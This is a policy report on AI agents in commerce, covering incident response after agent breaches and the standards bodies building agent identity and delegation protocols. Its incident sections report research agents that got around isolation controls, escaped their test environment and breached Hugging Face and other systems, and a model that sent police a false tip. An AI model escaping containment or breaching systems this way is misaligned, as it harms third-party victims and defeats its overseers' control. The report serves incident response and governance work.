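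A mistaken act may also have led to others, such as a freight booking and an order for more steel. The parties should reverse the most recent act first, since the freight company can't cancel a delivery that has already left. A shared order number in all the logs helps them find every act that resulted from the mistake.

Buyers can abuse easy rollbacks, for example by claiming that an agent malfunctioned when they have simply found a cheaper seller an hour later. The seller could limit this risk by allowing free cancellation for two hours after each order. After that, a buyer who wanted to cancel would need evidence of an error and would have to cover the seller's costs. Work would not begin until the two hours had passed, so customers with urgent orders may want to waive the cancellation period.

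### Hugging Face: an agent without a known owner

In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face could see what was happening but not who was responsible. On 16 July, it disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

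Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and OpenAI had earlier chances to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Only OpenAI had the records needed to find and warn other victims. On 29 July it was still working with outside advisers to confirm what its models had done to other third parties.

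Better identity standards would have made little difference in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says an internal research prototype, which the company did not intend to release, was mainly responsible. No public registry would have listed such a model, and an agent that breaks out of its test environment can't be expected to sign its requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around controls designed to isolate them from the internet. Stronger isolation and monitoring at OpenAI would have helped most, and neither requires an agreement with any other company.

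A shared emergency channel might have shortened the five days. Hugging Face could have sent the times of the attack and the network addresses involved to every large AI developer, and each could have searched its own logs. This would work only if the developers searched promptly and answered honestly.

Outside investigators can check those answers, but they need access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report behind Greenblatt's post, drew on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said an investigation should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether training had caused the behavior. METR accepts that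 such an investigation could take months, so it suggests narrower inquiries to publish basic facts sooner. Victims need the basic facts first because they can start repairs without knowing why a model misbehaved.

### Medicare: a notice after 84 days

TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach of the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. The portal belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The article gives two other examples of delay. Anthropic said a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

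Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. An agency with that policy would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to save the evidence from the day of the breach. Under the same policy, the companies in the Google case would have had no such evidence left, unless they had found the breach themselves.

The 84 days are counted from the breach, so they include both the time OpenAI took to discover it and the time it then took to tell Australia. A deadline for notices would help if OpenAI learned of the breach on day 5 and kept the victim waiting, but it wouldn't fix slow monitoring if OpenAI only learned of the breach on day 80.

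Services Australia could have blocked the agent from its portal if it had recognised the agent, and could have warned the people who use the service. OpenAI could trace the agent and stop it everywhere. Requiring agents to identify themselves might have helped if the agent was using the portal as an ordinary visitor would, because the portal could then have refused visitors without a credential. It would have helped much less if the agent found a way around the login. A duty to notify victims promptly would have helped in either case, once OpenAI knew about the incident.

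### Spain: a breach notice that worked

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notice of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that the agent used a known language model, searched for weaknesses, changed personal data and accessed invoices.

The AEPD's quoted statement doesn't establish Biometric Update's claim that the agent "went rogue". A criminal may have told the agent to do all of it, in which case better training in following instructions would not have prevented the breach.

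The affected organisation could close the account and repair the weakness. If the model ran on its developer's servers, the developer might be able to trace the customer and cut off their access. If the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, nobody else could stop the agent. An identity standard would again have had little effect, because attackers can leave out the signature.

The breach notification rules did work. European law generally requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty applies whether the intruder was a person or a program, so Spain didn't need a special rule for agents, and its regulator, the AEPD, could warn others. The organisation still had to discover the breach itself, which Services Australia may not have done.

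### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

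The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although deployers can use them too. According to National Law Review, the agencies want these organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. After an incident, an organisation should preserve the model, its logs and its rejected actions. It should restart only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should accept the remaining risk before training or testing resumes.

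The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system.

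"Uninstructed" excludes anything the agent does because an attacker told it to. If the purchasing agent buys a $140 mounting kit because of instructions hidden in a seller's page, the agencies would treat the purchase as instructed. It could be a control incident if the agent gets around its spending limit without such prompting. The distinction helps a lab find out whether its training produces agents that break rules on their own. An attack through hidden text is still a cybersecurity incident, so other procedures cover it.

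A victim can't use the distinction at first because it doesn't know why the agent acted. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust's article makes this point and notes that an investigator does have the agent's identity, permissions and a log. The parts firm has lost $140 in either case and should respond the same way.

A TechRadar article criticises the guidance more broadly. Four AI labs disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised acts by agents during training or testing between July and October, and the writer thinks, from his own tally, that the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached outsiders. None of the organisations affected was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance wasn't written for them. The article also objects that the guidance lists the model, the surrounding software, the computer and the network as places to monitor, but leaves out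 the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

The author's company sells security services to such organisations, but much of the criticism is fair. The claim that the document doesn't cover victims is overstated, though. One recommended practice is for labs to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were only a route to the final target. Another is to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. The guidance also calls for revoking credentials that an agent obtained, but only those under the lab's control.

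Victims can't enforce any of this. National Law Review's summary mentions no deadline for telling them, and a lab faces no penalty for ignoring a voluntary practice. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government authority. A lab could do both well without telling the owner of a website that was breached. A bill in the US Senate would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but a small shop would benefit only if somebody passed the report on.

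### What an outside victim can do

Suppose a seller of machine parts finds that a stranger's agent has changed the delivery addresses on 12 orders. The seller runs no agents and has no contract with whoever sent this one. The six steps below draw on TechRadar's advice to potential victims and on the duties the October guidance gives to labs. The steps can overlap, but the seller should first stop any parcels that are about to leave for the wrong addresses.

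1. Contact. The seller looks in its log for a signature, account or network address that leads to the agent's deployer or to a hosting company. It sends them the times, the affected systems and a request to stop the agent. It should also publish a monitored security address on its own website before any incident, because a lab that discovers a breach needs to know whom to tell.

2. Evidence. The seller copies its logs to a place the agent can't reach and turns off automatic deletion. It records who made the copies and when. It asks the deployer to preserve its own records and to send the part that concerns the seller. If the two accounts differ, the seller should rely on what its own system received until someone explains the difference.

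3. Suspension. The seller closes the account the agent used and cancels its tokens. Ending the agent's session isn't enough, because a valid token would let it return. The seller also changes any password or key the agent might have read, and looks for new accounts, permissions or automatic tasks that could give it another way in.

4. Notice. The seller tells the 12 customers which addresses changed and what to check. It may also have to tell a regulator. Under South African law, evidence of unauthorised access to personal information can be enough to trigger this duty, even if nobody has proved that the intruder copied anything, according to Mondaq's *The Bot In The Room*. Some firms have very little time. Financial firms in the European Union must report a serious incident within four hours of classifying it as serious and no later than 24 hours after detecting it, as Mondaq's *AFM Publishes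 Letter Reminding Firms Of DORA Reporting Requirements* explains. The seller should also warn any other company whose service the agent used along the way.

5. Repair. The seller restores the correct addresses from a copy made before the agent arrived, and confirms them with the customers. It then repairs the weakness and replays the recorded requests in a test system to see whether its alarms now respond. If it wants to let the same deployer's agents back in, it should first review each permission they had. A promise that the deployer has corrected the model is not enough.

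6. Compensation. The seller adds up its costs while the records are fresh. If the staff spent 30 hours on the incident at $40 an hour and the seller replaced three lost parcels worth $600, the total is $1,800. Its claim is strongest if its log links the loss to an identified deployer. Even then, the deployer may blame its software supplier or the company that developed the model, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than $1,800.

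Labs could spare small victims that dispute by promising in advance to pay documented repair costs up to a fixed amount, say $10,000, without arguing about fault. The labs could later recover the money from a supplier or customer. The promise wouldn't help a seller harmed by an agent that nobody can trace. The seller would have to pay for the damage itself or claim on its insurance, so it should find out now whether its policy covers losses caused by a stranger's agent.

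## Dividing the work among standards bodies

The order for 40 brackets already depends on the work of several organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) developed OAuth and the method of signing web requests. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defined the format of the credential used to verify the firm. The agents communicate through A2A, which the Linux Foundation hosts, and the payment mandate comes from a protocol that Google gave to the FIDO Alliance. None of these bodies has authority over the others, so a job that falls between the remits of two of them may have nobody working on it.

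### How settled a document is

If a software supplier says its agent "follows the IETF standard for audits", the parts firm should ask for the document's name and look up its status, because people use "standard" for very different things.

| What the supplier cites | Who has agreed to it | What the firm can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Individual draft | Its authors | Somebody has written down an idea |
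| Working-group draft | A group that has taken on the topic | The direction is likely to last, but details may change |
| Approved standard | The standards body, after full review | The details are stable enough to build on |
| Government guide | The agency that wrote it | Experts recommend this practice, usually without requiring it |
| Conformance test | Whoever runs the test | One version of a product followed the standard on the day of the test |
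| Deployed service | Its operator and users | The service works for somebody, though perhaps not for the firm's sellers |

Anyone can post an individual draft on the IETF's website. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a format for audit records and gives its intended status as "Standards Track". That label reflects the author's intention and doesn't mean that the IETF has approved the draft. The file name is a better guide to a draft's status, because individual drafts usually have an author's name after the word "draft", while drafts that a working group has adopted have "ietf". Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and the IETF (2026) tells readers to cite them only as "work in progress".

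WIMSE, the IETF group on identities for running software, is further along with its draft on workload credentials. In July 2026 the draft was in last call, the group's final chance to object before wider review. According to the IETF meeting notes, the remaining comments concerned details, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting.

Companies sometimes deploy standards before standards bodies have approved them. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and WIMSE with OAuth. They rated SPIFFE and WIMSE production-ready in April, before the IETF had finished the WIMSE documents.

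### Who does what

| Body | Part of the work | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, OAuth group | Tokens that grant access | OAuth 2.0 approved in 2012; joint session with WIMSE in November 2026 |
| IETF, WIMSE group | Credentials for running software | Credentials draft in last call in July 2026 |
| IETF, Web Bot Auth group | Signed web requests from agents | Group formed on 23 October 2025 to develop the drafts |
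| W3C | Formats for portable credentials | Verifiable Credentials 2.0 approved in May 2025 |
| OpenID Foundation | Login, consent and notices that access has ended | CAEP, a format for such notices, approved in September 2025 |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation | Identity and delegation for agents that use MCP | Received the MCP-I specification in March 2026 |
| FIDO Alliance | Links between agents and their users; payment mandates | Work on agent authenticators in early phases in August 2026 |
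| Linux Foundation | MCP and A2A | New MCP version on 28 July 2026; A2A has reached version 1.0 |
| ISO/IEC | How organisations manage AI | ISO/IEC 42001 published in 2023 |
| CEN-CENELEC and ETSI | European standards on AI and its security | ETSI security requirements for AI published in 2025; CEN-CENELEC writing standards for the AI Act |
| ITU | International requirements for agent trust and identity | Focus group opened on 9 July 2026 |

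The IETF's steering group, the IESG, decides which working groups may form, and its notice *WG Action* (IESG, 2025) created the Web Bot Auth group. At W3C, anyone can start a community group, but its reports are not W3C standards. One such group works on agent protocols, and Chang (2025) reports that it discussed using the OpenID Foundation's method for linking trusted organisations in A2A exchanges.

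MCP-I began at Vouched, an identity company that sells Know Your Agent checks. Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, then demonstrated it to a W3C community group in April, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* minutes (2026). Neither the donation nor the demonstration makes MCP-I an approved standard, but readers can easily overestimate its status because a search for it turns up the names of two respected bodies.

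FIDO's work matters most for private shoppers, because a website has little control over the agents they bring. According to NIST, FIDO is considering how to issue an agent with an authenticator tied to its user's identity. The ISO/IEC and European documents deal mostly with how an organisation should manage or secure its AI. The parts firm could use them to question its supplier, but they don't help a seller recognise a stranger's agent.

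### What happened to the IETF's agent proposals

People who want a new IETF working group usually first hold a "birds of a feather" session, an open meeting to discuss whether the problem is real and belongs at the IETF. Several proposals about agents went through this process in 2026, with mixed results.

If the sourcing agent buys a bearing for the parts firm, the request, the two grants and the payment may be spread across the logs of three companies. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposes a way to help companies match these records. It combines a common model for the records with a method for passing the information that links them from one service to the next. The proposal relies on existing standards for tokens, web requests and proof of what software is running, and only the record format would be wholly new.

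In the IETF email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati objected that AUDIT overlapped a good deal with WIMSE, OAuth and other work. Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz, two of AUDIT's proposers, had told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on that group's delegation work. On 6 July the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session.

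The proposers published a second version of their architecture as an individual draft on 7 September. Its IETF use cases include long-running agents and payments by agents. AUDIT got its session at the November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan, who attended. At the same meeting, the OAuth and WIMSE groups jointly discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth, whose client identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Neither discussion produced a standard. If the IETF forms an AUDIT group, the group will still have to adopt a draft, finish it and get it through review.

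A broader proposal, agentproto, had its session in Vienna on 23 July. It would keep the context of a task together while several agents work on it, so that a traveller could cancel the hotel and keep the flight. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record these shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
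| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

In non-binding votes recorded in the draft minutes, most people in the room wanted a group but rejected the scope it would start with. Some wanted to drop the overall framework and standardise only the few new pieces. The chairs sent the charter back to the mailing list for revision.

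A third proposal, DAWN, concerned how agents find each other. Hayes, in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, reports that it also had no charter after the Vienna meeting. So a dozen drafts on a topic can exist before any group has agreed to work on it.

### NIST's initiative and its identity project

NIST can bring companies together, test products in its laboratories and publish guidance, but it can't make private firms follow it. Its work on agents has two main strands, which readers often confuse.

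The wider strand is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and supporting US leadership in international standards bodies
- encouraging communities to develop and maintain open-source protocols for agents
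- funding and conducting research on the security and identity of agents

The other strand is the identity project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. It began with the February concept paper, on which NIST took comments until 2 April. NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents, what problems agents bring that other software doesn't, and which standards and technologies they rely on. Most of the 600 or more responses came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. NIST then published a blog post in August, a summary of the comments and the ten design tenets in October.

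The practice guide has not been published yet. According to Hogan Lovells, the plan is to build a demonstration in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products, then describe how to set it up and any problems that came up. The guide could help the parts firm's supplier far more than the tenets do, because it would show settings that work.

The project's status label could mislead a buyer about how soon that will happen. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the status as "Soliciting Comments", which usually follows "Preparing Draft" in NIST's stages, but the comments are on the concept paper and related resources. In mid-November NIST had not yet drafted the project description and was still asking whether a demonstration was the best approach. It takes comments on a rolling basis and gives no date for the guide. Part of the difficulty, NIST's Galluzzo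 has explained, is that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre starts such work.

### The ITU's focus group

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its security group, Study Group 17, is responsible for X.509, the certificate format behind HTTPS. On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, with the backing of 54 governments. Biometric Update reported that the launch drew more than 400 participants, including 48 companies.

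The focus group writes reports and specifications but can't issue standards. It hands its work to Study Group 17 or another body, which decides whether to turn it into standards. The group's first in-person meeting was due in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, followed by meetings in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2027 and in Dubai in the week of 4 May.

The group's main audience is governments. It has asked them for one-page descriptions of public services that agents might use, and the World Bank advises them to pilot a single transaction now, from granting authority to withdrawing it. The parts firm won't get a protocol from this work soon, but it might eventually be able to reliably check whether the purchasing manager can represent the company, since company registers belong to governments.

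### Which functions existing standards cover

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and judged what each standard does over the life of an agent's identity. No single standard covers all of it. The table sorts their findings by function.

| Function | Coverage | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proving which software is running | Covered | The proof doesn't extend to the model's instructions or next action |
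| Granting authority to one agent | Partly covered | OAuth permissions don't map onto agents' skills |
| Passing authority to further agents | Missing | Only early drafts would let every service check the chain |
| Carrying credentials to another company | Partly covered | Companies trust different issuers and read permissions differently |
| Withdrawing access quickly | Partly covered | Notices reach only services that subscribe to them |
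| Matching records between companies | Missing | Logs have no common format or link |
| Telling copies of an agent apart | Partly covered | Hardware checks make copying harder but don't rule it out |
| Checking that an agent pursues its principal's aim | Missing | Existing tools examine actions and software, not reasons |

SAML, an older standard for logging in to company software through a browser, is the only standard the review rejects outright, because it relies on a kind of browser session that agents don't have. The review is nearly as critical of regulations and guidance, which describe the risks but give engineers few details to implement.

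The review concludes that these gaps are structural and that engineering alone won't close them. This is convincing for the last row, since nobody knows how to prove what a language model is trying to do. It is less convincing for delegation and records, where the researchers themselves call for a production protocol and a standard for matching logs. Those are engineering tasks, though they also need companies to agree.

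### Jobs that nobody has accepted

A participant in the Vienna session pointed to a gap between existing groups. The proposed charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but their credentials expire soon after the work ends, and an auditor months later needs to know who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the planned analysis would list durable ownership as missing or treat it as already covered elsewhere.

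The same question applies to other jobs. The table lists the closest work for four of them. The last column is only a suggestion, and none of these organisations has accepted the task.

| Job | Closest existing work | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lasting record of who answered for an agent | Short-lived WIMSE and OAuth credentials | The foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, for companies |
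| Agree on terms for amounts, goods and deadlines | OAuth's detailed permission requests | The OpenID Foundation, with the payment networks |
| Maintain a list of issuers that sellers can trust | W3C credential formats | Payment networks or companies that filter web traffic |
| Run an emergency halt across platforms | CAEP notices that access has ended | A new association of platform operators |

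CAEP, the OpenID Foundation's format, nearly solves the technical side of the last job. It lets a company that withdraws access notify every subscribed service at once, without waiting for credentials to expire. But the format doesn't specify who judges alarms or who pays for false ones, so a technical working group shouldn't be given the whole job.

### Extending old standards or designing new ones

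NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo want to build on existing standards. They blame most early problems with agents on old bad habits, and argue that current standards already allow short-lived, narrow permissions. Companies also have staff and software for those standards. A new design would have to become as trusted as the current standards while agents are already in use.

The other camp thinks the old designs rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. OAuth is designed for a person to be present to give consent and for one program to call one service, while an agent may act hours later through three other companies. The August draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (IETF, 2026) reports that in many systems only the issuer's own policy prevents a later agent from getting more authority than an earlier one. A seller at the end of the chain can't check this from the token it receives, and it probably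 has no agreement with the company that issued it.

Both camps accept that functions are missing, so they disagree less than it seems. A workable rule is to extend a standard when the seller can still verify the result mostly with software it already has, and to design something new when no extension can give the seller the evidence it needs. AUDIT's plan roughly follows this rule.

### Open bodies and vendor projects

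MCP and A2A each came from a single company and spread before a traditional standards body had agreed on a charter. The main argument for this route is speed, because developers find out within weeks what fails and can change it in the next release. When the agentproto proposers presented a new layer for managing sessions, MCP's developers were about to remove sessions from their own protocol. At the same meeting, Stephen Farrell suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce a proof of concept and then fill the gaps.

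The argument for open bodies is that more people will accept their standards. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal opinion on the IETF's blog, says that an open body's work accounts for more uses and is usually adopted more widely than a single vendor's. A company may also shape a protocol around its own products, and its competitors have good reason to suspect this even when it doesn't.

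Giving a protocol to a foundation addresses part of that suspicion. Google no longer owns A2A, and outsiders can propose changes to it. But the companies that pay the most engineers can still write most of the text, and users of a popular protocol have little reason to rebuild it on a base designed by someone else. One participant in Vienna asked why the MCP and A2A communities would do so. According to the minutes, someone from MCP had proposed a change to the IETF charter, which is encouraging.

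Vendor projects seem well suited to standards for connecting agents to tools, where a poor choice means developers have to rewrite some code. Standards for identity and delegation need an open body sooner, because a seller has to accept evidence of identity and authority from a buyer whose software may come from the seller's competitor.

### National and international work

The NIST initiative aims at US leadership, and the announcement includes the phrase "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". There are also practical reasons to do this work nationally. Many of the companies that develop agents are American, NIST has laboratories to test their products, and one government can start a project without persuading 193 others.

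The main argument for the ITU is that it includes countries that such a project leaves out. Of the 53 countries and territories registered at Study Group 17's meeting in June 2026, 32 were World Bank clients, and 19 of those qualified for its fund for the poorest countries. The World Bank uses international standards when it sets purchasing requirements, so standards the ITU adopts can end up in government systems that an American guide would not reach.

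Critics of the ITU can argue that consensus among governments takes time and that the engineers who build agents mostly work elsewhere. Agent-related work items in the ITU's Study Group 17 have grown from eight to 25 in a year, but this shows only that the group is more active, and the added work could increase overlap with other standards bodies. The group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, says the ITU started early because agents already act without verifiable identity or proof of authority. In Vienna he asked the IETF to use the ITU's work and not to redefine what others were already doing.

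The two levels can be compatible if NIST tests designs and takes the successful ones to international bodies. Differences in law are harder to remove. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent that meets the European Union's transparency rules may still break China's labelling rules. Even if engineers design a message with room for both labels, they can't decide which law applies.

### One standard, twelve versions

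Two agents may be unable to deal with each other even if everyone adopts the same standard, because standards bodies often win agreement by allowing several options. Suppose a credential standard allows two signature formats, three ways to state a spending limit and two ways to check for revocation. That makes 12 possible combinations. If every buyer and seller chose one at random, only about one pair in 12 would match, although all of them would be following the standard.

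In practice, most users would choose popular options, so more pairs of agents would match. The rest would need translation software. An implementer in Vienna complained of dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. Connecting every pair among 20 frameworks takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connectors, while connecting each one to a common format takes 20.

The simplest remedy is a profile, a short document that specifies one option for each choice in a particular trade, such as orders for machine parts under $10,000. The purchasing agent and the seller's agent could then ignore the other 11 versions. Somebody has to maintain the profile, and firms that chose a different option have to pay to switch.

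Tests show whether the companies have interpreted the profile the same way. Each could send the others a valid order, an expired grant and a payment $1 over the limit, and check that every system accepts the first and refuses the other two. A laboratory that tests products one at a time might miss disagreements that appear when two products exchange messages.

Standards bodies can reduce overlap through liaison agreements, under which they share drafts and comment before approval. Less formal contact is more common. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* anticipates coordination with open-source projects through people who take part in both. This is quick and takes little effort, but the groups lose contact when one of those people changes jobs. Naming an owner for each gap in the standards would be more reliable, because other groups would know whom to ask and could see when the work had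 stalled.

None of these remedies gives strangers a reason to trust each other. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the ITU focus group, points out that human digital identity has had standards for years and still works poorly across borders. A country can refuse another country's credentials even when both use the same format.

### Who can afford to take part

Joining is often free. Anyone can write to an IETF mailing list, and the ITU focus group requires only an ITU account. The main expense is staff time. If the parts firm had an engineer follow one working group for four hours a week at $60 an hour, it would spend $12,000 over 50 weeks. Three trips to meetings at $3,000 each would raise the total to $21,000, more than ten times the purchasing agent's budget. ISO also charges for copies of most of its standards.

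Employees of Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba presented the agentproto proposal in Vienna. These companies have networks and products to protect, but they also have engineers who know how such systems fail, so excluding them would make the standards worse. However, nobody in the group runs a shop with six employees, so it may approve a design that needs a full-time identity specialist, a cost that large companies can spread over millions of customers.

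Otsuka and colleagues expect strict identity rules to produce two tiers of agents. Large firms' agents would have managed credentials, while sites would turn away agents from honest hobbyists and small companies that have no staff to manage credentials. Some of those users would keep running their agents unmonitored, which would defeat the purpose of the rules.

AI could help small firms follow the discussions, for instance by summarising drafts, but it could also make participation harder if members let agents post for them. The W3C community group that heard about MCP-I has banned non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message comes from an identifiable person. The ban seems sensible, since a large company could otherwise flood the list with agents' messages.

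Trade associations could pay one engineer to represent several hundred small sellers. Standards bodies could make that engineer's job easier by accepting short descriptions of a problem, as the ITU does, and by refusing to approve a design until a small team has built it from the published text alone. Reviewers would then learn before approval whether building the design requires a specialist.

### When providers ignore the result

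Most of these standards are voluntary, and more people tend to offer to write them than to implement them. At a meeting in Vienna, 137 participants said they would write or review agentproto drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. Some participants may have lacked the authority to commit their employers, and the protocols didn't exist yet. Still, Eliot Lear reminded the meeting of an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody deployed.

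A provider may have sound reasons not to adopt a standard, such as doubts about the design or the cost of changing a working product. It may also prefer that customers can't easily leave. A standard won't change that preference, so the pressure has to come from somebody the provider depends on. A payment network could refuse agents without a verifiable mandate, and a government could buy only products that pass a named test. Legislators could require a function, such as a way to trace an agent to its owner, and let industry choose the protocol.

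Such pressure can also lock in a bad standard, especially if a government names a draft in a contract and the IETF later changes the draft. Buyers should therefore require a specific approved version that has a test, and treat drafts as experimental. The parts firm has too little money to influence a large AI company, but it can ask its software supplier who tested the version it uses.

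## Putting the work in order before wide adoption

Some of the missing standards and infrastructure are useless until others exist. A reputation score, for example, means little while a dishonest dealer can buy a new name for a dollar. The companies, standards bodies and governments that share the work therefore need to do it in order, while people are already using agents.

### What depends on what

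Chan and colleagues suggest that an organisation with few resources might begin with tools that are useful even if few others adopt them, such as oversight layers and rollbacks. The table applies that test to the main functions.

| Function | What can start now | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps and local records | All of it, since a firm sets and keeps these itself | Nothing |
| Incident contacts | A monitored address and agreements to share warnings | Tracing a stranger's agent, which needs identity |
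| Delegation | Limits that the firm's own payment service enforces | Grants that strangers can check, which need identity |
| Certification | Laboratory tests | Linking a test result to the agent that places an order, which needs identity |
| Reputation | Records of deliveries and complaints in a fixed format | Scores, which need identity and months of real trade |
| Emergency halt across platforms | Halts on a single platform | A shared halt, which needs identity and a rule on who pays for false alarms |

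Identity comes first because strangers cannot rely on five of the six functions without it. No one yet issues agent credentials, and this delays those five functions as well as the work on identity.

Incident contacts are the easiest place to start. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations share warnings about agents' behavior even without a common identity system. A firm can test its contact address by sending a message on a Saturday night and seeing how long someone takes to answer.

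Reputation takes the longest to build because it depends on completed orders, which nobody can rush. Suppose 50 buyers each place 20 orders a month in a six-month pilot. That makes 6,000 orders, or 30 for each of 200 sellers. A seller with 30 perfect orders could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%, so its record would not justify paying it a large sum in advance. The pilot should still record late deliveries and complaints from the first day, under names that sellers can't easily change, so that each seller's records can be linked later.

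Other work can wait until agents can use it. Chan and colleagues give the example of commitment devices, which are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. The parts firm doesn't need one of its own for a $1,850 order, because ordinary escrow will do.

### A schedule for the shared work

The table below uses invented durations to show how the order of tasks affects the finishing date. The identity profile takes 12 months, the delegation profile 9, and the conformance tests and the pilot 6 each.

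| Task | Months, one after another | Months, with tests written early |
|---|---|---|
| Identity profile | 1–12 | 1–12 |
| Delegation profile | 13–21 | 13–21 |
| Conformance tests | 22–27 | 13–18 |
| Pilot | 28–33 | 22–27 |

Writing the tests alongside the delegation profile cuts the total time from 33 months to 27. If work began in January 2027, the pilot would end in March 2029 instead of September. The test writers could also fall three months behind without delaying the pilot. They would find ambiguous sentences in the profile while there was still time to fix them, but would have to rewrite some tests when the profile changed.

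Starting the delegation profile before the identity profile is finished is riskier. Starting three months early would cut the total to 24 months, but if a late change to the identity profile then caused four months of rework, the total would be 28 months, one month longer than waiting. On these numbers, the early start saves time on average if the chance of rework is below 75%.

Past standards have often taken longer. OAuth 2.0 took the IETF 30 months, from the first working-group draft in April 2010 to publication in October 2012. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption behind HTTPS, took 52 months. A profile should be quicker because it only chooses among options that others have already specified. But if the identity profile took as long as OAuth 2.0, the schedule would grow from 27 months to 45.

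But a pilot doesn't have to wait for formal approval. Websites get certificates from Let's Encrypt through a protocol called ACME. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that a group was already developing the protocol in 2012, and that the service opened to the public in December 2015. The IETF published ACME as a standard in March 2019, more than three years later. The IETF's review found weaknesses, which the protocol's second version corrected. Early users got a working service sooner but had to accept changes to it.

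The schedule also leaves out the time needed to set up an issuer. Let's Encrypt opened 31 months after its founders combined their two projects in May 2013. If work on an issuer for agents began on the same day as work on the identity profile and took as long, the issuer would open four months after the pilot ended. The pilot would need a temporary arrangement, such as a trade association that checks 50 buyers and 200 sellers by hand.

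### Web encryption: a free service after twenty years

HTTPS was about 20 years old in 2015, yet 55–70% of browser page loads still didn't use it. Aas and colleagues blame the cost and difficulty of certificates. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single site, and administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate. About 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

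Let's Encrypt had to remove the cost and the manual work together, since an organisation can give away millions of certificates only if no employee has to handle them. By May 2019 it had 13 full-time staff and had issued more than 538 million certificates. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs the service, writes that it could not have launched without IdenTrust, an established company that used its existing certificate to vouch for Let's Encrypt's. A new issuer of agent credentials would probably need a similar sponsor.

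According to ISRG, the worldwide share of encrypted connections rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives 39% as the starting point, so the size of the increase depends on the measure, but the share at least doubled in both accounts.
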